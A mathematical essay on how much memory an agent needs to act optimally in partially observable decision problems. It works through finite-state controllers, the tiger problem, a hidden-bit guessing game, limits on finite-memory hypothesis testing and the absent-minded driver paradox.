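The rate of one bit for one bit also applies only to entropy. One bit about the direction of a skid can make the difference between a safe journey and a fatal one, and that difference in utility can be arbitrarily large. Replacing entropy with expected utility in the theorem doesn't give a useful bound. An open-loop regulator achieves the largest possible gain in utility if the system always starts in the state that allows that gain and the regulator always makes the response that produces it. Sensing can't increase this gain, so the resulting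 bound never requires any information. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) mentions a more useful extension, by Delvenne and Sandberg, to convex cost functions.

### Is mutual information a model?

Mutual information is in one respect a better candidate for a "model" than the function in the 1970 theorem, because a constant response has none, so the putter fixed at 63 degrees no longer counts as a model. But the one-bit regulator needs only a wire from the sensor to the switch. Although the wire carries all the information there is, it doesn't predict what flipping the bit will do, which the person who connected it had to know.

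A regulator can also have information and use it badly. Suppose it turns the tray back by twice the distance the tray has moved, so that a tray at 1 ends at 7 and a tray at 3 ends at 5. Its responses carry 2 bits of information about the tray, but all eight final positions are equally likely, so it hasn't removed any entropy. It therefore seems best to treat mutual information as necessary for a model of the current state, but not sufficient.

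*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) calculates how much information an optimal policy carries about how the world works, as opposed to its current state. It assumes a world with n states and m actions, where every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. If the reward is fixed and isn't the same in every state, then by symmetry each of the mⁿ deterministic policies is equally likely to be the best one. Learning which one is best therefore gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information about which world the agent is in. With four states and two actions, that is 4 bits, far too little to specify the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues could recover those probabilities only because their agents had to pursue many goals.

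### Small regulators in a large world

If an agent has n internal states and its state fixes its response, its responses can carry at most log₂ n bits about its surroundings. An agent with 16 states is therefore limited to 4 bits. If it faces 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely disturbances, which have 20 bits of entropy, and Ashby's condition holds, the outcomes still have at least 16 bits of entropy, whatever the agent's design.

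This sounds hopeless, but the agent may not need a constant outcome. Under Ashby's condition, each response leads to a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so the number of disturbances that the agent can handle is at most

number of responses × number of acceptable outcomes.

The agent with 16 responses could therefore succeed every time if 65,536 outcomes were acceptable. A thermostat needs only two responses partly because several temperatures are acceptable, and partly because the room's walls and air absorb most outside disturbances.

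A small agent can also act many times. Suppose the regulator of the plain turntable can only leave the tray alone or turn it back one position. Each response carries at most 1 bit, but by turning the tray back whenever it isn't at 0, the regulator removes all 3 bits within seven steps. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports that physicists have extended the Touchette–Lloyd bound to repeated actions of this kind, for physical entropy. But the regulator needs time between disturbances. If someone spins the tray again before every step, two responses cannot bring the entropy below 2 bits.

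This regulator needs no memory, because it can look at the tray before each turn. If it could look only once, it would have to remember how many turns were left, from zero to seven, which would take eight memory states.

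## Can a finite machine carry out an optimal policy exactly?

The turntable regulator that can look only once needs eight memory states, because it never has more than seven turns left to make. A finite machine can therefore carry out its optimal policy exactly. Whether other agents can do the same depends mainly on whether their task has a last step. If it does, some finite machine is always large enough in principle. If it doesn't, some optimal policies need only a few memory states, while others need infinitely many.

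### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory states, including a starting state. One rule gives the action for each memory state, and another gives the next memory state from the current one and the latest observation. The peg board for the tiger problem is a finite-state controller whose memory states are the holes. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lets the action depend on the latest observation as well, which makes the controller a Mealy machine instead of a Moore machine. The two kinds can follow the same policies, because a Moore machine can store the latest observation in its memory state.

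Yu and Bertsekas (2008), in *On Near Optimality of the Set of Finite-State Controllers*, also allow a controller to choose its action and its next memory state at random. With or without this randomness, the controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain with finitely many states, so solving linear equations gives the controller's expected reward.

A finite memory can hold more than the recent past. Suppose a guard must lock a gate every night if an alarm rang on the first night. Two memory states are enough for this, but a guard who remembers only the last hundred nights will eventually forget whether the alarm rang. *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2022) calls memory limited to a fixed number of recent steps "finite recall", and shows that in some POMDPs an agent with finite recall can't come close to the best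 long-run average reward.

### Tasks with a last step

In the 1970 theorem, a regulator observes the system's state and responds once. If there are finitely many states, it needs only a table with one response per state. With twenty states and two possible responses, the table has twenty one-bit entries. A regulator that receives a noisy signal needs one entry per possible signal.

If the agent acts several times, the table becomes a policy tree. The node at the top gives the first action, and one branch for each possible observation leads to a node with the next action. With k possible observations and T actions, the tree has

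1 + k + k² + … + k^(T−1)

nodes. For four actions in the tiger problem this is 15. Each node can hold any of three actions, so there are 3¹⁵ trees, about 14 million. Since the number is finite, at least one tree is the best for a given starting belief. A machine can follow this tree exactly by keeping track of its current node.

With 100 actions the tree has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ nodes, which no real machine could store. But many nodes have identical plans below them, and Kaelbling and colleagues merge such nodes to turn the trees into a much smaller graph. In the tiger problem, an agent that starts from even odds can choose its action from the number of actions left and the lead of one sound over the other since the last reset. After k actions the lead is somewhere between −k and k, so 100 actions require at most

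1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199 = 10,000

memory states.

### Which endless policies fit into a finite machine?

Without a last step, the tree is infinite, but merging its nodes may still leave a finite graph. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from automata theory, gives a test for whether it does.

Take a policy that doesn't randomize and that gives an action for every finite sequence of observations. The agent's earlier actions need no separate record, because the policy and the observations determine them. Call two sequences u and v equivalent if the policy takes the same action after both, and continues to do so whatever further observations follow. In symbols, for every continuation w, including the empty one,

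action after uw = action after vw.

A finite-state controller can carry out the policy exactly if and only if the sequences fall into finitely many classes of equivalent sequences.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that a controller with n memory states carries out the policy. If it is in the same memory state after u and after v, then any continuation w leads it through the same states and actions in both cases, so u and v are equivalent. So there are at most n classes.

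The condition is sufficient because the classes themselves can serve as memory states. The policy assigns the same action to every sequence in a class, so each memory state determines an action. Two equivalent sequences remain equivalent when the same observation follows both, so the current memory state and the next observation determine the next memory state. The resulting controller is the smallest one that carries out the policy.

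Chakraborty and colleagues call a policy regular if a finite-state controller can carry it out. In one example, a robot moves on a small grid with dangerous squares and sees only the colour of the square it is on. One policy is to try to move right three times, then alternate between two safe squares forever, using their colours to choose the direction. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, so the robot reaches safety with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Although the task never ends, the policy needs only four memory states, because the robot counts its attempts up to three and then doesn't need to track how long it has been alternating.

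One can also group histories by what the world will do next, instead of by what a policy does. Ivanov (2025), in *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory*, puts two histories in the same group if they give the same probabilities of future observations, including rewards, for every sequence of future actions. An agent with one memory state for each group can act optimally, but there may be infinitely many groups.

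This grouping can also use more memory than necessary. In Ivanov's example, an agent sees five digits, each 0 or 1, and must then report whether at least three were 1s. It can do this with four memory states, for a count of 0, 1, 2, or at least 3. After four digits, counts of 0 and 1 have the same future, because the right answer will be "fewer than three" either way. But an agent that merges them must also track how many digits remain, which the counter doesn't need to do. According to Ivanov, no memory built by merging his groups is as small as the counter. Two optimal policies, or two ways of carrying out one policy, can therefore need different amounts of memory. A proof that no finite controller is optimal must rule out every optimal policy.

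### Five memory states for the tiger problem

In the endless tiger problem, a finite controller can be optimal. One example is the peg board, when the discount factor is 0.95 and the agent starts from even odds. Its five holes, numbered −2 to 2, record the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right. The peg returns to 0 after the agent opens a door.

The two sides are symmetrical, so there are only three values to find. Let V₀, V₁ and V₂ be the expected total rewards from leads of 0, 1 and 2 on either side. Then

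V₀ = −1 + 0.95 V₁

V₁ = −1 + 0.95 (0.745 V₂ + 0.255 V₀)

V₂ = 6.68 + 0.95 V₀.

In the first equation, listening gives a reward of −1 and always produces a lead of 1. In the second, the next sound agrees with the lead with probability 0.745 and otherwise returns the lead to 0. In the third, 6.68 is the expected immediate reward for opening a door when the probability of being right is 0.970.

Substituting the third equation into the second gives V₁ = 3.73 + 0.915 V₀, and substituting that into the first gives V₀ = 2.54 + 0.869 V₀. The solution is V₀ ≈ 19.4, with V₁ ≈ 21.4 and V₂ ≈ 25.1. An agent that listened forever would receive −1 at every step, which is worth

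−1 / (1 − 0.95) = −20.

Opening a door at a lead of 1 would be worth −73.6 from the start, and waiting for a lead of 3 would be worth 16.3.

These comparisons don't yet prove that the five-state controller is optimal, because some more complicated policy might do better. For that we need the Bellman equation. With a discount factor below 1 it has only one bounded solution, so it is enough to check that the controller's values satisfy it at every belief the agent could reach. That means comparing each action with the alternative of doing something else once and then returning to the rule:

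| Lead | Open the better door | Listen once, then follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −26.6 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 25.1 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 27.8 | 25.4 |

The controller never reaches a lead of 3, but a different policy could, so the proof must also cover leads of 3 or more. At those leads, the agent would open the same door whatever it heard next. Listening first would add a penalty of 1 and delay everything else by a step, without changing the decision. The five-state controller therefore takes a best action at every lead.

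Kaelbling and colleagues found this rule numerically, by calculating the best plan for more and more remaining steps. From 56 steps onwards the plan's structure stayed the same, so they joined the last layer of the graph to itself. *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the optimal policy as listening until the believed probability for one side passes a threshold, and uses a discount factor of 0.9. With that discount factor and 85% accurate hearing, the same five memory states are still optimal, but they are worth only 8.5.

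Less reliable evidence requires more memory. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the agent's hearing accuracy to 65%, it had to hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other before opening a door. Keeping track of that difference, from −5 to 5, takes eleven memory states. The researchers also noted that nobody knew how to bound the size of an optimal controller from the size of the problem.

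### Finitely transient policies

The five memory states depend on starting from even odds. If an agent starts with a probability of 0.6 for the left, its optimal policy is to open the right door once left leads by two sounds, but to open the left door only once right leads by three. A lead of two for the right brings its probability for the right to 0.955, and opening a door isn't worthwhile until about 0.960.

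Sondik studied this more general problem in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978), where he introduced finitely transient policies. For such a policy, the beliefs can be divided into finitely many regions so that the policy takes the same action for every belief in a region, and any given observation after that action takes all of those beliefs into the same next region. The agent then needs to remember only the region, not its exact belief.

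For the tiger problem, one can build these regions step by step. Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. The action changes at p = 0.960 and, by symmetry, at 0.040, which gives three regions. The middle region must be split further because a sound from the left raises p from 0.810 to 0.960. After that sound, an agent whose p was just above 0.810 will open a door, while one whose p was just below it will listen again. So 0.810 and 0.190 must also be boundaries.

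The new boundaries create others in the same way. A sound from the left moves a belief of 0.430 to 0.810, which adds boundaries at 0.430 and 0.570. A sound from the right moves a belief of 0.883 to 0.570, which adds boundaries at 0.883 and 0.117. The process then stops, because every belief that leads to an existing boundary is either a boundary itself or lies where the agent opens a door and starts again. The eight boundaries make nine regions, so nine memory states are enough for any starting belief. An agent that starts at 0.5 visits only five of them.

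In other problems the process may never stop. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, found many parts of Sondik's paper unclear and gave a revised definition. They proved that a policy that divides the beliefs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries is finitely transient exactly when its expected cost is piecewise linear, meaning that the graph of the cost is made of finitely many straight or flat pieces. In the tiger problem the graph has nine pieces, one for each region.

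The number of straight pieces in the optimal value function gives a second test for a finite controller. Plotted over the beliefs, a controller's expected reward from a given memory state is a straight line or flat surface, like the value of a fixed plan. The agent starts in whichever memory state is best for its belief, so a controller with n memory states has a value function with at most n pieces. The same holds for controllers that randomize, for which *Sparse Stochastic Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2012) gives the equations. If the optimal value function has infinitely many pieces, no finite controller can be optimal from every starting belief.

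Hansen's *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* states that an optimal finite controller exists whenever the optimal value function is piecewise linear and convex, but may not exist otherwise. In one of its examples, a company chooses each period whether to market a luxury or a standard product. The company can't observe whether consumers prefer its brand, and this preference changes over time, but a finite controller is still optimal.

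### A guessing game that no finite machine plays perfectly

No finite controller can play the following simple game optimally. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1, and the bit never changes. At each step the agent receives an observation that matches the bit with probability 0.8, and then guesses the bit. The only reward is 1 for each correct guess, with a discount factor below 1, and nobody tells the agent which guesses were correct.

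If d is the number of 1s observed minus the number of 0s, the probability that the hidden bit is 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + 4⁻ᵈ).

This is above ½ when 1s are in the majority and below ½ when 0s are. Guessing doesn't affect the bit or the later observations, so an optimal agent guesses the likelier value at each step. That is the majority value so far, or either value after a tie. Guessing the minority value after even one sequence of observations lowers the expected total, because every finite sequence has some chance of occurring and every step has some weight.

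Now suppose that a controller with n memory states always follows the majority. Consider what it remembers after 1, 3, 5, … , or 2n + 1 observations, all of them 1s. These are n + 1 different sequences, so the controller must be in the same memory state after at least two of them. Call their lengths i and j, with i the smaller, and let i + 1 observations of 0 follow each:

- The shorter sequence now has one more 0 than 1s, so the agent must guess 0.
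- The longer sequence still has more 1s, because j is at least i + 2, so the agent must guess 1.

But in both cases the controller was in the same memory state before the 0s arrived and has received the same observations since, so it makes the same guess, which is wrong in one of them. For example, a controller with two memory states might be in the same state after 1 as after 111, and would then make the same guess after 100 as after 11100.

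A finite controller that makes random choices can't be optimal either. If it were, it would have to guess correctly with probability 1 after every sequence without a tie. We could then replace each random choice with a fixed one that the controller sometimes makes, much as Conant and Ashby did in the last step of their proof. This would give us a finite controller without randomness that always followed the majority, which we have just shown is impossible.

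The tiger problem also has infinitely many possible beliefs, but there each sound the agent listens for lowers its total reward, and opening a door makes everything it has heard irrelevant. In the guessing game, observations don't reduce the reward, and they stay relevant indefinitely. For example, a majority of 1s in the first thousand steps may still determine the correct guess at step two thousand.

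If the hidden bit can change, the game may become easy for a finite machine. Suppose the bit flips with probability 0.2 before each observation. However sure the agent was of the old bit, its probability that the new bit is the same is below 0.8, and one contrary observation brings it below ½. The latest observation therefore always decides the guess, so the agent needs only two memory states. Its belief still depends on the whole past. For example, after one, two and three 1s in a row, its probability for 1 is 0.8, 0.895 and 0.918, and further 1s bring it closer to a limit without reaching it. So a finite machine can carry out an optimal policy even when the number of possible beliefs is infinite.

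### A counter that grows very slowly

In the original game, the agent can play perfectly by storing the lead d. After t steps the lead is a whole number between −t and t, so the number of bits needed to store it is about

log₂(2t + 1).

After a million steps, storing the lead takes 21 bits, 20 for its size and one for its sign. Doubling the length of the game adds about one bit. A 64-bit counter could track the majority over more than nine billion billion observations, which would take 292 years at a billion observations per second.

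No other design can use much less memory than this. In the proof above, the longer sequence has at most 4n + 1 observations, so a controller with n memory states guesses wrong on some sequence of at most that length. To be exact for a million steps, a controller needs at least 250,000 memory states, or 18 bits.

The impossibility result therefore applies only to a machine that has a fixed size and must play perfectly forever. A machine that can add a bit of memory from time to time can play perfectly forever, and a modest machine of fixed size can play perfectly for longer than anyone is likely to need.

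A finite controller can also be enough when the agent only has to exceed a target, rather than reach the maximum. Chakraborty and colleagues consider agents that must avoid bad states forever with a probability above some threshold. They prove that if any policy achieves this, a finite controller does too. Within some fixed number of steps, such a policy must have a probability above the threshold of reaching a belief from which safety can be guaranteed. The controller uses a finite tree to follow the policy for up to that many steps, and when it reaches such a belief, it switches to a safe policy that needs only finite memory.

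### Exact posteriors and finite memory

Under the four conditions of Wentworth's two-stage theorem, an optimal memory must take different values after any two signals that lead to different posteriors. If infinitely many posteriors are possible, and the later decisions are varied enough to separate all of them, the memory must have infinitely many possible values.

In the hidden-bit example, suppose an agent can collect any number of observations before choosing between a ticket that wins if the bit is 1 and a lottery whose chance of winning, L, could be anything from 0 to 1. Each lead has its own posterior, and when L falls between two posteriors, the best choice differs between them. An agent with n memory values must treat some of these posteriors alike, so it will choose wrongly for some values of L. No finite agent in this situation can meet all of Wentworth's conditions.

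In the guessing game, the agent only ever decides whether 1 or 0 is likelier. If no more evidence were coming, it could store the answer in one bit and forget the lead. It has to remember the lead because later observations may reverse the majority. A run of ten 0s, for instance, changes the correct guess if 1 was ahead by 9 but not if it was ahead by 11. Future evidence thus forces the agent to keep more information, as the varied decisions do in Wentworth's theorem. The theorem doesn't apply directly, though, because Wentworth assumes that what the agent learns later carries no information about the hidden state.

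An agent that doesn't face such varied demands can be optimal without its memory matching its beliefs. When the hidden bit flips with probability 0.2, each of the two memory states corresponds to infinitely many beliefs. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that an agent can also have the same belief at two different times but be in different memory states.

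Wentworth's third condition keeps the entropy of the memory low, and this entropy can be small even if the memory has infinitely many possible values. Suppose that after each observation of the hidden bit there is a probability of ½ that it was the last. The number of observations then has an entropy of 2 bits. There are two observations on average, and each adds at most 1 bit, so the whole record has an entropy of at most 4 bits. The record determines the lead, so the lead's entropy is also at most 4 bits. The agent would seldom need much memory, but because the lead can grow without limit, no fixed amount would always be enough.

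## How close can a finite machine come?

A machine of fixed size can't follow the majority forever, because the lead it has to store can grow without limit. But with enough states, it can come as close as we like to the best possible score. The number of states needed depends on how much the distant future counts toward the score.

### Rewards that fade

With a discount factor γ below 1, late rewards hardly matter. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards. Take an optimal policy, follow it for T steps and then do anything at all. The first T rewards have the same expected values as before. Each later reward can fall short by at most R, so the total loss is at most

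R(γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + γᵀ⁺² + …) = Rγᵀ÷(1 − γ).

The effect of discounted rewards after step T shrinks to zero as T grows, so for any ε > 0, some T makes that effect smaller than ε. A finite tree of actions and observations is enough to follow a policy for T steps. Every POMDP with discounted rewards and finitely many states, actions and observations therefore has an epsilon-optimal finite controller, one whose expected total discounted reward is within ε of the best.

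In the guessing game, where each observation matches a fixed hidden bit with probability 0.8, R is 1. With a discount factor of 0.95 the best expected total is 19.23. To come within 0.1 of it, we need 20 × 0.95ᵀ to be at most 0.1, which first happens at T = 104. The full tree has one node for each sequence of up to 104 observations, or about 4 × 10³¹ nodes.

A clipped counter does the same job with 105 states. It adds 1 for each observation of 1 and subtracts 1 for each 0, but ignores any observation that would take it beyond 52 or −52. It guesses 1 when it is above zero and 0 when it is below. The count is exact until the counter reaches 52 and ignores another 1, which takes at least 53 observations. After that, the count understates the lead of the 1s, so 1 is still the majority while the count is above zero. The counter needs at least 52 more steps to come down to zero, where it may guess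 wrong. The first wrong guess therefore comes no earlier than step 105, after the steps that matter. The same argument applies at −52.

Even 105 states is far more than the game requires, because the truncation bound allows for every guess after step 104 being wrong. Solving the linear equations for smaller counters shows that one clipped at ±3 falls 0.107 short of the optimum, while one clipped at ±4 falls only 0.023 short, so its nine states are enough.

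### When every step counts equally

Now suppose the agent wants to maximize its long-run average reward, without discounting. Truncation doesn't help here, because the average depends only on what happens after the first T steps.

An agent with unlimited memory averages 1 in the guessing game, since its expected number of wrong guesses over the whole game is less than one. An agent that goes by the majority of the last three observations is right 89.6% of the time. It needs six memory states, even after merging sequences that lead to the same guesses from then on. A counter clipped at ±2 has only five states and is right 96.2% of the time. A window has to hold seven observations to beat it, and is then right 96.7% of the time. The counter does better because a 1 that arrived long ago can still affect its position, whereas a window drops each observation after a fixed time, however one-sided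 the evidence has been.

Yu and Bertsekas proved in 2008 that a finite controller can come within any ε of the best long-run average, provided that this best average is the same from every starting belief. A problem with two hidden states illustrates their argument. Suppose that, over a long stretch of k steps, some policy averages within 0.01 of the best when it starts from even odds. Its average from even odds is the mean of its averages from the two states. Because the best average is the same from both states, neither of the policy's averages can be noticeably above it, so neither can be more than about 0.02 below it. The policy is therefore nearly optimal wherever it starts, so the agent can follow it for k steps, erase its memory and begin again.

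In the guessing game, this means discarding a thousand observations and starting over. Doing so adds less than one wrong guess per thousand, so the average stays above 0.999. The resulting controller needs to store only a window of recent events and its place in the block, and Yu and Bertsekas show that it doesn't need to randomize.

In one example, taken from Platzman, the agent chooses at each step between looking at a signal and guessing the hidden bit. Looking earns no reward, and the agent doesn't find out whether its guesses are right. A finite controller can look K times, count the signals and then repeat the more likely guess forever. If the signals are right 80% of the time, nine looks give an average reward of 0.98, and more looks bring it closer to 1.

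An agent that tracks its exact belief can't reach 1 in this game either if it has one fixed action for each belief. If it guesses before it is certain, its belief doesn't change, so it repeats that guess forever and may be wrong. If it never guesses, it earns nothing. An agent with a clock can average 1 by looking at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because it keeps learning while looking on a shrinking share of steps. Randomness would also work if the agent looked less and less often as it became more certain. But without discounting, a deterministic policy that uses only the belief may also be at best epsilon-optimal.

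### Windows that never get long enough

Yu and Bertsekas's condition fails when something that happens at the start matters forever. Chatterjee and colleagues proved without this condition that for every POMDP, every starting belief and every ε, some finite-memory strategy comes within ε of the best long-run average. The strategy may now have to be built for a particular starting belief.

Remembering a window of recent events may still not be enough, as with the guard who had to remember an alarm from the first night. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, an operator learns on the first day which of two machines she has. Both buzz after quiet periods of random length. On one, she must press a button once after each buzz, and on the other she must never press it. Any mistake stops production for good. One bit of memory is enough for perfect performance. But if she remembers only a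 window of fixed length, a quiet period will eventually outlast it. At the next buzz she has to treat the two machines alike, so she can get at most half of the best average.

To prove the general theorem, Chatterjee and colleagues built a strategy that works in blocks of fixed length. Between blocks, the agent keeps only a set of lists. It groups its possible starting states by long-run reward and, for each group, lists the states it could have reached by now. The lists contain no probabilities, much like the beliefs that Virgo and colleagues attribute to a thermostat. Finitely many states allow only finitely many possible lists, so a finite memory is enough.

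The theorem is useful in practice because small relative errors in the transition probabilities have only a small effect on a finite-memory strategy's reward, so a designer whose model is slightly wrong can still rely on the strategy. But the theorem doesn't specify how much memory is enough, and no general procedure can compute a sufficient amount from the POMDP.

The answer also depends on what "long-run average" means when the running average never settles. Chatterjee and colleagues score a strategy by the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning. If we use the highest such level instead, a finite machine can fall far short of the best possible score. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to start on or off, and an agent that can't see it can only flip the switch or wait. The agent earns 1 at each step when the lamp is on. If it waits before each flip for much longer than all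 the time that has already passed, the running average swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so its score is 1. A finite machine without observations eventually repeats a cycle of actions and scores at most ½ on average.

### The best five-state memory

For the guessing game we can say exactly how good a machine of a given size can be. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied an agent that has to tell two hypotheses apart from a stream of observations while storing one of m values. As Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, restate their result, if the hypotheses are equally likely at first, the long-run error is at least

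1 / (1 + λ^((m−1)/2)), where λ = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)).

Here p and q are the probabilities of observing a 1 under the two hypotheses. In the guessing game p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so λ = 16. The limit for a machine with m states is 1/(1 + 4^(m−1)), which is 1/257 for five states.

To see where it comes from, take a machine that can get from any memory state to any other. For each state, let r be the share of time the machine spends there when the bit is 1, divided by the share when the bit is 0. Number the states so that r₁ is the smallest and rₘ the largest, and draw a line between states k and k + 1. In the long run the machine crosses this line upwards as often as downwards, whatever the bit is.

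An observation of 1 is four times as likely when the bit is 1 as when it is 0, and an observation of 0 is a quarter as likely. Upward crossings are therefore at most 4rₖ times as frequent when the bit is 1, while downward crossings are at least rₖ₊₁/4 times as frequent. Since the two kinds of crossing balance,

rₖ₊₁ / 4 ≤ 4rₖ, so rₖ₊₁ ≤ 16rₖ.

Across all m states, rₘ is at most 16^(m−1) times r₁. Now suppose that the machine is wrong with probability e whichever value the bit has. It guesses 1 with probability 1 − e when the bit is 1 and e when it isn't, so (1 − e)/e is at most rₘ. In the same way, e/(1 − e) is at least r₁. Dividing the first by the second gives

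((1 − e)/e)² ≤ 16^(m−1),

and solving for e gives the limit. Unequal error rates for the two values can't lower the average.

The five-state clipped counter is wrong 3.8% of the time, almost ten times the limit. Yet the odds that the bit is 1 differ by the full factor of 16 between neighbouring states, and at state 2 they are 256 to 1. Most of the counter's errors occur while it is in the middle.

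Randomness fixes this by making the machine reluctant to leave the ends. When it stands at 2 and sees a 0, it moves down only with some small probability, and it does the same at −2 when it sees a 1:

| Probability of moving off an end after a contrary observation | Long-run share of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary clipped counter) | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.83% |
| 0.01 | 0.43% |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 1/257, or 0.39% |
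| Exactly 0 | 5.9% |

The machine never quite reaches the limit. If it never leaves an end, it stays at the first one it reaches, which is the wrong one with probability 1/17. A machine that rarely leaves an end is also slow to correct itself. When the probability is 0.01, a machine at the wrong end takes about 170 steps on average to get to the right one. This delay doesn't affect the long-run average, but it would affect a discounted score.

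In this game, randomness saves less than one bit of memory. A deterministic counter clipped at ±4 has nine states and is wrong 0.24% of the time, which beats the limit for five randomized states. Hellman (1972) proved in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that, for every problem of this kind, a deterministic machine with a fixed number of extra bits can beat the best randomized one. That number depends on the problem but not on the size of the machine.

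For small machines, though, randomization can make an enormous difference. Hellman and Cover (1971) showed in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any number of states there are problems in which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than chance, while a randomized machine with two states is almost always right. Suppose a coin lands heads either once in a million tosses or once in a trillion. A two-state machine can guess "million" after each head and switch back to "trillion" after each tail with a probability of one in a billion. It is wrong about one time in a thousand. A deterministic machine with ten states cannot delay the switch for about a billion tails.

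Berg and colleagues bounded how fast a deterministic machine's error can fall as the machine gains states. For the guessing game, their bound implies that adding two states to a large deterministic machine can reduce its error by a factor of at most about 5. Adding two states to the clipped counter reduces its error by a factor of 4, so the counter is close to the best deterministic design. With randomness, the factor is 16.

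A clock helps even more. Berg and colleagues mention a four-state machine of Cover's whose error approaches zero because its rules change over time. One way to do this is with one bit for the current guess and another to record whether a run is still unbroken. The machine alternately checks for a run of 1s and a run of 0s of a set length. If the run is complete, it changes its guess to match. The required length grows slowly enough that runs of the true value keep turning up, but fast enough that runs of the false value eventually stop. However, the machine needs a clock to change its rules, and a clock that runs forever needs unlimited memory of its own.

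### A driver who can't count exits

Windows, counters and finite-state controllers are all agent states, meaning summaries that the agent updates from its last summary, its action and its latest observation. An agent-state policy chooses actions based on such a summary. The belief state is an agent state that keeps all the relevant information. When a summary leaves some of it out, a deterministic policy may no longer be enough.

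The best-known example is the absent-minded driver, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man has to take the second exit on a motorway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

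If he always exits, he gets 0. If he always drives on, he gets 1. If instead he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Even a fair coin gives him 1.25. With one bit of memory, he could go home every time and get 4.

The 1970 theorem doesn't apply to this driver, because the regulator in the theorem responds only once. Like the robot without memory in the corridor, the driver uses the same rule more than once on one journey, so he can act differently at the two exits only by tossing a coin. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomness can help only in cases like this, because if an agent can never meet the same information twice on one path, some deterministic plan is at least as good as any random one.

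They were more interested in a puzzle about what the driver should think when he reaches an exit. If he follows the best plan, he reaches the first exit every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so he might reasonably put the probability that he is at the first exit at 0.6. If he then recalculates the best p for both exits, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, so he wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect.

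In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is a paradox. It disappears if the driver decides only what to do at this exit and takes his behaviour at the other one as given. Exiting now gives him 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on gives him 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where 2 is his expected payoff at the second exit if he keeps to the plan there. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reach the same conclusion when they treat the driver as a series of separate selves. This seems the more natural way to describe his choice, since his decision at one exit can't change what he does at the other.

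### When old observations stop mattering

A window works well if observations lose their influence with age. This property, called filter stability, means that two agents who start with different beliefs end up with similar ones if they take the same actions and see the same things.

Take two agents in the guessing game, one of whom starts out 99% sure that the bit is 1 and the other 99% sure that it is 0. The table shows their probabilities for 1 when the bit may flip with probability 0.2 before each observation, and when it never changes:

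| Latest observation | Bit may flip: first agent | Bit may flip: second agent | Fixed bit: first agent | Fixed bit: second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 0.509 | 0.997 | 0.039 |
| 0 | 0.447 | 0.204 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.779 | 0.655 | 0.997 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.854 | 0.999 | 0.139 |

An observation of 1 multiplies both agents' odds by 4, which leaves the difference between the logarithms of their odds unchanged. Each possible flip pulls both agents towards even odds and reduces that difference to at most 0.6 of what it was. After ten steps, at most 0.6% of the original difference is left. An agent that remembers only the last ten observations, and starts from a default belief before them, will therefore have nearly the right belief.

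*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) turns this into a performance guarantee. If every step shrinks the difference between any two beliefs by at least a fixed fraction, whatever the agent does and sees, then the error in the optimal value from using a window falls exponentially with the window's length. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) uses a similar condition and traces it to noisy observations and to dynamics that mix the states.

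Such guarantees can be very loose, because they have to hold for the worst observation at every step. In the flipping game, the worst step shrinks the difference in probability by only 6.25%. After ten steps, the guarantee still allows the two agents above to differ by as much as 0.51, but the calculation with odds shows they can't differ by more than 0.014.

The condition also excludes problems in which windows work well. When two agents are estimating a fixed bit, a history with equally many 0s and 1s leaves their beliefs exactly as far apart as they began. But long histories of that kind are very rare. On nearly all long histories, both agents become almost certain of the bit's true value, and the more common value in a long window is almost always the right one.

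Kim therefore averages the difference between beliefs over only the histories that arise under a given policy. The difference is how far probability would have to move to turn one belief into the other. If the average difference shrinks by a factor ρ per step, apart from a constant factor, then the belief an agent can form from its last H observations and actions differs from the full belief by at most a constant times ρᴴ.

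The expected cost of a controller that uses the full belief can be calculated from either the full belief or the belief based on the window. If the costs are smooth enough and the actions are bounded, the two results differ by at most a constant times ρᴴ/(1 − γ). Kim tested this on a simulated object with a sensor that measures its position with noise and doesn't measure its speed. As the window grew from 0 to 100 steps, the difference between the beliefs fell roughly exponentially, and the difference in cost fell in proportion.

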